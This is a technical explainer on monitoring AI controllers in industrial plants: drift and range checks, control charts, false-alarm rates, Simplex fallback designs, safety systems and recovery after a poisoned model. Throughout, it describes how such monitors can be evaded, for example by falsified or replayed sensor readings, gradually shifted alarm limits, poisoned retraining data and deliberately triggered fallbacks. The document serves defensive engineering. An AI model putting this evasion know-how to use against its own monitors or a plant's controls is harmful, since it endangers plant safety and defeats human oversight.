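| Signal | Example of a check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range and freshness | The tank level is between 0 and 1,000 mm and less than ten seconds old | Broken sensors, lost connections | Plausible false values with current timestamps |
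| Distribution of inputs | This week's levels resemble those in the training data | Drift, changed scaling | Replayed readings, short attacks |
| Versions | The model, settings and server software match the approved list | Unauthorised or failed updates | A poisoned model that staff approved, weights altered in memory |
| Response time | The answer arrives within 500 ms | An overloaded or crashed server | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
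| Outputs | The forecast is within its usual range | Badly damaged weights, default values such as zero | Plausible wrong answers |
| Agreement with a simpler model | The AI's chemical dose is close to that from a fixed formula | Faults in the model or its server | False inputs that both models use |

Range checks are easy to run and raise few false alarms, but they detect little. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) altered recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but it typically flagged none of the altered readings until they became extreme, and then only 11% of them.

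A freshness check needs to look at more than the timestamp, because a frozen sensor can keep sending the same value with a new timestamp. One detector that measured how quickly readings changed gave frozen readings a higher anomaly score than normal ones only about 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A frozen sensor has no noise, so its readings change less than normal ones. A detector based on principal component analysis, which compares the levels themselves, separated the two almost perfectly.

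To check for changes in distribution, engineers often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide a signal's range into bins and compare the share of new records in each bin, p, with the share of training records, q:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

A common rule raises an alarm when PSI exceeds 0.2. With ten bins and only 50 new records, chance produces a PSI of about 0.18, so small samples often cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without any drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, averaged less than half a day with an alarm at either sample size. Singh used census data, but a plant that compares 24 hourly readings a day with its training data would have the same problem with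 PSI.

Monitoring takes time too. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a network monitor beside a PLC that delayed messages by about 2 ms and had no measurable effect on the control loop. The prototype that Deb, Pawar and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRO* took about half a second to assess each event. The bottle camera has 500 ms to spare, so waiting for a check that slow would use up the whole margin. If the check ran separately, the bottle would pass the reject arm before an alarm sounded.

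### A control chart for predicted downtime

CISA and ASD's ACSC give an example of monitoring a maintenance model that can read plant data but not change it. The model predicts equipment downtime. Statistical process control, a method factories have long used to find unusual variation, flags outlying predictions. Staff follow the results on a dashboard, ideally within their existing control screens, and the system logs the time, inputs and outputs.

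The agencies do not give a formula. A common choice for single values is

control limits = mean ± 2.66 × average moving range

where the moving range is the size of the difference between one value and the next. According to Advantive's *Formulas and Tables*, this sets the limits three standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose the model predicts each day how many hours a generator will be out of service over the next month. Ten predictions from a normal period (engineers would usually use more) are 20, 22, 21, 19, 20, 18, 19, 21, 20 and 20 hours. Their mean is 20 and the nine differences between consecutive predictions average 1.33, so the limits are 20 ± 3.5, or 16.5 and 23.5 hours. A prediction of 26 or 14 hours would raise an alarm. The low value deserves just as much attention as the high one, because an attacker who wanted to hide a failing bearing would push the prediction down.

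If the predictions follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside the limits by chance about once in 370, as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates, so daily predictions produce about one false alarm a year. After a real change, the average number of points until an alarm is 1 divided by the chance that each point triggers one. A shift of 3.5 hours has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm each day, so detection takes two days on average. A shift of one standard deviation, about 1.2 hours, has a 2.3% chance each day and takes 44 days on average. The fictional company in the guidance wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure, so the generator could fail before the chart showed a problem with the predictions.

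IEEE's *Control charts* describes extra rules for finding smaller shifts. One raises an alarm when eight points in a row are on the same side of the mean. It would find the 1.2-hour shift in about 19 days on average, but would also add a false alarm roughly every 255 days.

These figures are calculated as if each prediction were independent of the last. In practice, today's prediction uses mostly the same data as yesterday's, so the two may differ very little. If so, the average moving range is too small, which makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent. Engineers also need to keep the limits fixed until someone approves a change. If software recalculates them from recent predictions, an attacker can shift them gradually, much as an attacker can poison a detector through retraining.

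### Why most alarms can be false

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events. Suppose a monitor checks a plant every minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal minutes. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it raises about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If one 60-minute attack occurs and the monitor flags 90% of its minutes, that adds 54 correct alarms:

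share of alarms that are real = 54 / (54 + 526) = 9%

The 54 correct alarms would all come within an hour, which should make them easier to notice. But after investigating hundreds of false alarms, staff may not check the first few correct ones.

A simple remedy is to sound the alarm only after several flagged minutes in a row. How well this works depends on whether false flags are independent. This affects how the 526 false flags are spread over time, but not their total. The table compares independent false flags with clustered ones, where each has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

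| Flagged minutes needed | False alarms a year, independent | False alarms a year, clustered | Average wait if 90% of attack minutes are flagged | Average wait if 30% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 526 | 1.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 in a row | 0.5 | 263 | 2.3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3 in a row | 0.0005 | 131 | 3.7 minutes | 51 minutes |

Requiring two flags in a row almost eliminates false alarms and delays detection by little more than a minute if flags are independent, but it only halves false alarms if flags are clustered. Requiring consecutive flags also works badly against faint attacks. If the monitor flags only 30% of an attack's minutes, requiring three in a row would miss a 60-minute attack about 31% of the time.

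False alarms probably cluster in practice, because the same cold night or worn valve affects many readings in a row. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which uses electricity measurements to look for hidden computing, found 100 to 1,000 times as many false alarms on real meters as a model of steady random noise predicted. The study's data did not show that the false alarms were independent from hour to hour. An operator should therefore run its detector on several months of its own records and count the false alarms before relying on a figure like 0.0005 a year.

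### Telling process change and wear from an attack

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. Suppose a model predicts a flow of 30 litres a minute when a pump runs, but the flow meter reads 27. The residual of 3 litres a minute could have at least four causes.

| Cause | Maintenance record | Reading on a portable flow meter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff installed a finer filter | Lists the new filter | 27 |
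| The pump is worn | No recent work | 27 |
| Dirt has built up in the flow meter | Cleaning may be overdue | 30 |
| An attacker has altered the reading | No explanation | 30 |

An engineer can use a portable meter, which has to be independent of the plant's network, to tell a real change in flow from a false reading, and the maintenance record to account for the filter. These checks don't distinguish a dirty meter from an attack, so the engineer can then compare the number on the installed meter's own display with the one in the historian. If the display shows 30 and the historian shows 27, something changed the value between them. If both show 27, the next step is to clean or replace the installed meter. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI results in similar ways, using other sensors or their own senses.

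Several detectors can raise the same false alarm, so agreement among them is weak evidence of an attack. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), two alarms shared by many detectors coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns. A third came when a very high tide followed a high river flow, conditions that can clog a water intake. Staff may have prevented a failure that day, in which case the detectors had found a real danger that was not labelled in the records. The researchers needed information from an oceanographic institute and the nuclear safety authority to explain these alarms.

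Maintenance records can also be misleading. Deb and colleagues suggest that when an engineer's computer scans the network during an approved maintenance window, the system should refer the scan to a person instead of blocking it. But the attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant struck during maintenance, and staff blamed a contractor. The reviewer should therefore ask the contractor whether the work included the change that raised the alarm.

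Rules based on how equipment works can help separate real events from false ones. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, used recordings from a small research reactor at Purdue University. They inserted data from earlier shutdowns to make the reactor appear to shut down while it was still at high power. In a real shutdown, the control rods move and the neutron count falls. In the most elaborate attack, the researchers falsified the neutron count, its rate of change and the rod positions, but not the signal that shows whether each rod is moving. The reported positions changed while the rods appeared to be still, which broke a rule at 94% of the suspicious points tested. None of the points from genuine emergency shutdowns broke it.

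The system declares an attack when two consecutive readings break a rule. Detection would have been much harder if the attacker had also falsified the movement signal. A faulty position sensor could break the same rule, but the researchers did not test sensor faults. The results therefore show that the method can tell an attack from a shutdown, but not whether it can tell an attack from a broken sensor.

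### Accuracy and delay in recent tests

The reactor study also shows how averaging delays detection. A model predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead, and the monitor averaged the prediction error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, over the last 5 and the last 60 seconds. It raised an alarm if the short average exceeded 0.07 or the long one exceeded 0.04. If the error jumps from 0 to 0.10 and stays there, the short average crosses its threshold after four seconds. If the error jumps only to 0.05, the short average never crosses its threshold, and the long one takes 49 seconds.

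Dahm and colleagues report 93% accuracy and a false positive rate below 1%. The monitor detected 81% of the seconds under attack, and most of those it missed came at the start of an attack, before the false readings had begun to fall. Each attack lasted 70 seconds, so the typical delay in detection was probably about 13 seconds. In normal operation, the monitor flagged 0.8% of seconds, or about 29 an hour, which could mean frequent interruptions.

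Detectors can perform much better on simulators than on real equipment. Blakely altered readings from a simulated chemical plant and from the sodium facility in the same kinds of ways, and tested 11 detectors on both. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so Blakely allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each kind flagged. The statistical group includes principal component analysis, and the neural group includes an autoencoder.

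| Change to the data | Real, statistical | Real, neural | Simulated, statistical | Simulated, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A neural detector that looked excellent on the simulator could therefore be almost useless at the real facility. The statistical methods did well partly because the facility ran steadily almost all the time. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, but the records contained no start-ups or shutdowns to test this. Blakely set the alarm thresholds using the detectors' training data, which may have favoured some of them, and counted flagged readings but did not measure how soon the first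 alarm came.

An accurate detector can still be slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on simulated control tasks, including one in which observations arrived late. The most accurate detector took an average of 323 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm. The fastest took 73, but was barely better than chance at telling delayed data from normal data.

How much delay a plant can accept depends on how long its equipment takes to reach a safe state. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, looked for attacks that a detector notices only when the plant's recovery procedure can no longer work. They confirmed 392 on three testbeds. Two published detectors raised the alarm too late for recovery in 72% and 80%, respectively, of the attacks they detected. The researchers searched for such cases, so these shares do not apply to attacks in general. Engineers also confirmed one such case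 at a working fertilizer plant.

In one case, a water tank overflows at a level of 100. When the operator responded, the level was 96 and rising by 1.5 a second, and the inlet valve took three seconds to close, so the level would reach 100.5 before the flow stopped. An alarm one second earlier would have narrowly prevented the overflow. Engineers can do the same calculation for their own equipment to choose how many consecutive alarms to require. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) recommends pairing its detector, which waits for sustained evidence, with a faster mechanism for processes that need a quick response.

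A daily check can be enough for planning. The French electricity company EDF uses a system called TAMIS to check production forecasts, each with 48 half-hourly values for the next day. TAMIS compares each forecast with about three years of history and sends experts a short list of the most unusual ones (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026, *From Benchmarks to Production*). The experts found that this reduced alert fatigue. TAMIS also counts missing values, because a gap can be a sign of trouble.

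The researchers tested TAMIS on 6,931 human-labelled days, 376 of them abnormal. Their measure, like the F1 score, accounts for both missed anomalies and false alerts, and a perfect score is 1. TAMIS scored 0.84 on the main dataset, compared with about 0.05 for random guessing, but only 0.59 on hydroelectric data and 0.56 on data from thermal plants. Most false alarms came from conditions unlike those in the training data. This is the strongest evidence here for a monitor that staff use in practice, but the test covered unusual forecasts in general, so it does not show how well TAMIS would catch a deliberate attack.

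### Logs that investigators can use

A log of inputs and outputs lets engineers replay an incident through a trusted copy of the model. Deb and colleagues propose recording an identifier, the time, the equipment type, the source and destination, the model's input and score, and the action taken. A plant should also record the versions of the model and server software, the alarm threshold, the sensor's timestamp and the time the reading arrived. The difference between those two times would reveal a delayed reading if the clocks are correct.

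Engineers should log measurements both before and after the data pipeline processes them. In the earlier example of a changed divisor, a log with only the scaled value of 0.5 would look normal, but one that also held the original 700 mm would expose the change. Recording 44 signals once a second, at eight bytes per number, takes about 30 MB a day. Camera images take far more space, so a plant might keep all of them for a few days and only the unusual ones for longer.

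The log should go immediately to a separate computer that accepts new entries but does not let the AI server change old ones. Otherwise, an intruder on the server could erase the evidence, or staff could lose it by accident, as staff at the Polish heat plant did when they reset the PLCs. The Triton attackers spent at least a year in the corporate network, so a log that covers only the last month may not reach back to the start of an intrusion.

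Engineers can also use the log to find out why a monitor missed an attack. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) distinguishes three causes in detectors that use residuals. The detector's model of normal operation may be out of date, the attack may produce residuals much like normal ones, or the scoring and threshold may miss a clear difference between the two. Retraining on verified data could fix an outdated model, and a better threshold could fix the scoring. If the attack's residuals look normal, the plant needs another measurement.

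## Falling back to safe control and restoring the system

Detecting a failure is only useful if the plant can run without the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for falling back to conventional automatic or manual control when staff cannot trust the AI. The agencies also want safety and incident procedures to cover how staff can bypass or replace each AI system.

### The Simplex design

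Engineers can let an AI control equipment without first proving that the AI is always safe. In the Simplex design, a complex controller, such as the AI, runs the process while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while it can still keep the process safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update running controllers.

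The safe controller doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. At a waterworks, it could be a fixed formula that wastes some coagulant but keeps the water within safe limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating the AI's capability from its authority. The AI can propose any action, but its commands reach the equipment only while certain safety conditions hold. The monitor can also block or change a single unsafe command and leave the AI in control, a method called shielding.

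The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the plant within its limits. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test for this. The monitor calculates whether the plant would stay within its limits if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safe controller then took over permanently. If so, the complex controller continues. Otherwise, the monitor switches immediately.

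### When a tank has to switch

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 100 cm. The level can rise by 2 cm a minute, the safe controller needs five minutes to stop the inflow, and the sensor may read 1 cm too low. The highest reading at which control can safely switch is

limit − (rate of rise × stopping time) − sensor error = 100 − (2 × 5) − 1 = 89 cm

When the reading is 89 cm, the true level may already be 90 cm, and the water can rise another 10 cm before the inflow stops.

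This calculation assumes that the monitor checks the level continuously. If it checks once a minute, the level could rise another 2 cm before the next check, so control has to switch at 87 cm. Engineers also need to use the fastest rise the AI could cause rather than the usual one. If the AI could open a second valve and make the level rise by 3 cm a minute, the switching level under continuous checks would be 84 cm.

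A lower switching level is safer, but it takes control away from the AI more often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the AI's freedom depends on how precisely engineers know which states the safe controller can recover from. If the engineers knew only that the valve took between five and eight minutes to close, they would have to assume eight minutes and switch at 83 cm.

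### A switch that relies on a false reading

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard Simplex design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The design therefore protects against a faulty AI but not against false measurements. If an attacker lowers every level reading by 15 cm, a full tank reads 85 cm and control never switches to the safe controller. Switching by hand would not help much, because the safe controller would receive the same false level.

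Delayed readings can also make the switch to safe control come too late. If readings arrive three minutes late, the true level is 95 cm when the monitor receives a reading of 89 cm. The tank starts to overflow two and a half minutes later, when the safe controller is only halfway through stopping the inflow.

The monitor needs a measurement that the attacker can't change by the same route. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer faults than simple copies do. For the tank, engineers could wire a mechanical float switch, which trips when the water lifts it, directly to the valve. An intruder on the network could not alter its signal, although someone at the tank could jam the switch.

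The monitor and the safe controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* warns that the safety guarantee holds only if both work correctly in every control cycle. If they share a server with the AI, an intruder could crash all three at once.

An attacker might also trigger the fallback on purpose. A false reading of 90 cm would take control away from an AI that was working well. This would do little harm to a tank, but at a treatment plant like K-water's, staff might have to go back to much slower laboratory tests. *Safety Graph* (2026) uses a simulated chemical plant to study how safety responses can expose a plant to further attacks. For example, if staff turn on a vendor's remote access whenever the AI fails, an attacker could make the AI fail in order to get in.

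### Why the safety system stays separate

If the AI and its fallback both fail, a safety instrumented system can still bring the process to a safe state using its own sensors, logic and actuators. In the tank example, it could close a second valve when a second sensor reads 95 cm. If that valve closes within a minute and the sensor reads no more than 1 cm too low, the level would reach at most 98 cm.

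Sharing any part with the ordinary controls weakens this protection.

| Shared part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One false reading misleads the AI, the fallback and the safety system |
| Logic | An intruder who reprograms one controller disables both normal control and shutdown |
| Valve | One stuck valve defeats both |
| Network | An intruder on the AI server can try to reprogram the safety controllers |

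The Triton attackers reached a plant's safety controllers through a poorly separated network. Operators may still have a good reason to let an AI read data from such controllers, such as a record of recent shutdowns. A data diode would allow this without opening a path back into the safety system.

Functional-safety standards give little support for putting a learned model inside the safety system. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, rates software techniques for four levels of safety integrity. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at the three higher levels and makes no recommendation at the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in and around safety functions but sets no requirements.

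A learned model is harder to certify than a fixed rule. In the tank example, engineers can test a rule that closes a valve at 95 cm by checking a few readings on either side of that level. A neural network may respond to combinations of many signals, and each retraining can change its behaviour, so an earlier assessment might no longer apply. For now, the safest approach is to design the safety system as if the AI could issue the worst possible command at any time.

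### Tests on physical machines

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two real machines, a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and a small four-wheeled rover. In both cases, a single circuit board ran two isolated virtual machines. One held the neural network, and the other held the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to the motors.

For the pendulum, the monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of its moving parts:

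index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of angles and speeds, and P is a matrix the researchers chose to fit the region from which the safe controller could recover. An index of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 marks the edge of that region. When someone pushed the pendulum, the neural network began to lose control and the monitor switched to the safe controller. The monitor returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. A tank's monitor could likewise switch to the fallback at 89 cm and return control to the AI only below, say, 70 cm.

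The monitor also checked that the network was sending new commands, so it could respond to late commands as well as wrong ones. A new command was due every 4 ms, and the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 ms.

The rover drove along a 20-metre corridor, using a laser scanner to measure distances. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s as it approached an obstacle, and stopped it if it got too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms of the scanner detecting the box. A person then had to confirm that the neural network could take over again.

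In another test, the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop. This shows that a simple speed limit can contain a compromised AI. It doesn't show whether the limit would work with false measurements, because the researchers did not alter the laser readings, which both the monitor and the network used.

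Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and do not give a failure rate. The rover could also reach a safe state simply by stopping. Some chemical reactions continue to produce heat after the feed stops, so the safe controller has to keep the cooling running. It needs working equipment and correct measurements for much longer than the rover did.

### Handing control to people

If the fallback is a person, the switch has to happen much earlier. Suppose the tank's operator needs four minutes to notice an alarm, check it and decide what to do, and then five minutes to stop the inflow. The alarm has to sound at 100 − (2 × 9) − 1 = 81 cm. If the operator also has to walk ten minutes to a hand-operated valve, the alarm has to sound at 61 cm. A tank whose level is normally between 50 and 80 cm would set off that alarm during ordinary operation, so it would need an automatic fallback.

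Even if staff have enough time, they may be out of practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operators may also miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. The risk probably grows as the AI improves, because operators have fewer reasons to intervene. The agencies suggest that involving people in the AI's decisions helps keep them trained. A plant could also turn the AI off for one planned shift a month, when the staff who know the process best are there to help.

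Recent survey data suggest that many plants do not know how well manual control would work. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a 17 November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, urges the US government to make resilience a central aim of its AI security policy. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the report cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

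The figure comes from a survey of 696 practitioners published a week earlier by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, explains that the question was about safe production without central SCADA or distributed control systems.

| Could critical processes run manually for more than 48 hours? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
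| Fully | 15% |
| Partially | 34% |
| Don't know | 40% |
| Other answers | 11% |

The survey therefore does not show that 85% of plants would have to stop. Among respondents who did not answer "don't know", a quarter said they were fully capable. The question is also about a much worse failure than losing an AI. A waterworks that loses only its dosing model still has its PLCs and control-room screens. But an operator who disconnects the whole control network to stop an intruder would face that worse failure.

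Senior managers were more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every leader who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office systems, and 62% expected to use manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many leaders took part. Companies that sell industrial security products also sponsored the research. Even so, the leaders' confidence seems poorly tested. They said plant managers and frontline operators had to attend only 58% of incident exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

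An organisation may also have a plan that it cannot carry out. An earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation, but it did not cover whether they could keep this up for two days.

Two days may not be enough either. Hinton reports that 42% of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey put a facility or system out of action for more than a week. Operators would need enough trained people for several shifts, but 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of respondents are deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages. This could make the problem worse if the AI replaces people who know how to run the plant by hand.

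SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant manually. In its 2025 survey, organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). This may be because better-run organisations are more likely to include technicians, but a drill would still reveal practical problems, such as a valve that nobody can turn.

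### Containing the intrusion and keeping the evidence

When staff suspect that an intruder has tampered with an AI, they should first move the equipment to its fallback and then block the AI's commands. Blocking the commands first could leave a valve at its last setting with nothing controlling it. Staff should also stop all retraining and the automatic deletion of old backups, because the oldest backup may be the only clean one.

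The next step is to disconnect the AI server from the network but leave it switched on, since its memory may hold the only evidence of altered weights. Investigators need copies of:

- the contents of memory
- the model file and its settings
- the logs from the server, the historian and the PLCs
- the training data and the record of each retraining.

This can conflict with a quick recovery, as it did at the smaller Polish heat plant. If people are in danger, restoring control has to come first. In other cases, taking a few minutes to copy the logs could prevent weeks of uncertainty about which data to trust.

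Staff are more likely to remember these steps if someone has written them down. CISA and ASD's ACSC want incident response plans to cover both attacks on AI and AI failures. Christopher found that 57% of respondents had a dedicated incident response plan for industrial systems in 2025. Discussion exercises, which 68% used, were the most common way to test a plan. Staff can decide in a discussion who may turn off the AI, but they won't find out whether a backup is readable.

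### Finding the last clean model

Suppose a plant retrains an anomaly detector every Sunday on the last 12 weeks of data. An intruder starts falsifying a tank level just after one of these sessions, and staff discover it five weeks later. The model trained just before the intrusion is the last one that might be clean. The five trained since then all learned from suspect readings, and every backup made in that time may contain those readings too.

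The bad data remains after the intruder is removed. The next table shows what would happen if the sensor was repaired after week 5 but staff left the false readings in the historian and kept retraining the model.

| Model trained at the end of | Suspect weeks in its training data | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Week 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Week 5 | 5 | 42% |
| Week 12 | 5 | 42% |
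| Week 16 | 1 | 8% |
| Week 17 | 0 | 0% |

New models would therefore keep learning from suspect data for 11 weeks after staff found the intrusion. If each retraining starts from the previous model's weights, even the week 17 model could retain some of that data's effect.

Backups create a similar problem. If the plant keeps daily backups for 30 days, on day 35 of an intrusion the oldest backup is from day 5, and no clean copy is left. In the 2025 SANS survey, respondents took more than a month to detect 17% of incidents and more than three months to detect 9%. These figures come from only about 73 respondents who had an incident, and the detection time was unknown for another 13% of incidents. Still, they suggest a plant should also keep one backup from each month for at least a year, on storage that an intruder in its network cannot change.

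The start of the intrusion may be uncertain. Investigators need to find out when the intruder got in, when the first false reading reached the historian and when a model first trained on it. These dates can be months apart. An intruder may explore for a long time before altering anything, in which case some models trained after the break-in would be clean. The intrusion may also have begun before the earliest login on record, if the logs don't go back far enough.

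Independent measurements can narrow down when the false readings began. Suppose staff checked the tank with a measuring stick eight weeks ago and the result matched the historian, but a check two weeks ago differed by 10 cm. The false readings could have started at any time between the two checks. Unless other evidence rules out the earlier weeks, the plant should treat all data after the first check as suspect and go back to a model from before that check, even if the oldest suspicious login is only five weeks old.

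### Restoring the data and the model

Engineers should rebuild the AI server from trusted installation files, because restoring a complete copy of the old machine could bring back the intruder's software. They can then restore the historian's data separately. They should keep the five suspect weeks of data in a quarantined copy for investigators, marked so that no training program can use it.

If the intrusion did start five weeks ago, the plant can return to Model 0 after checking the file against a hash stored elsewhere. It can also train a new model on data from the 12 weeks before the intrusion, if it still has that data. Retraining takes longer but avoids relying on an old model file.

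Both options produce a model that is five weeks out of date. This may not matter in a plant that changes slowly. But if staff installed a larger pump in week 3, the old model will flag the pump's normal flow as an anomaly. The plant may have to rely on fixed alarms until it has collected enough verified data with the new pump. Staff should use readings from the suspect weeks only if they can confirm them from an independent source, such as a neighbouring company's flow meter, even for sensors that seem unaffected.

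Restoring the model does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. If a maintenance model classified a bearing as healthy for five weeks, someone has to inspect the bearing. Staff also need to review any alarm thresholds, chemical doses and work orders that changed during that time. An inventory of the systems that use the AI's output makes this much easier.

### Retesting and reconnecting

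Before reconnecting anything, the plant has to close the route the intruder used and check the affected sensor against a portable instrument. Otherwise, the restored detector could start learning from false readings again the following Sunday.

Engineers can then test the restored model on the frozen reference set, including its examples of faults and attacks. They should also test the fallback. In the tank example, they could raise the level slowly under supervision and confirm that control switches at 89 cm and the inflow stops within five minutes. If the valve now takes six minutes, they have to lower the switching level to 87 cm.

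The AI should get its authority back in stages. It can first run beside the fallback without controlling anything, then make recommendations that an operator approves, and finally send commands within narrow limits. Like the rover, it should need a person's confirmation before it takes control again. Each stage should last long enough to include the conditions in which a hidden fault would matter. A dry week may reveal very little about a dosing model, because the water turns cloudy when it rains heavily.

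Recovery can take a long time. In 2025, 19% of the incidents in the SANS survey took more than a month to clear up after containment. In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day if an attack forced them to use manual control or rebuild the control systems. Among those who tested their plans every year and included industrial systems in their continuity planning, the figure was 46%. The 2026 figures are respondents' estimates, and Hinton cites research by the data-backup company Cohesity that found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. A plant with a good fallback can restart production before the AI is ready, so staff have less reason to reconnect a model they have not finished checking.
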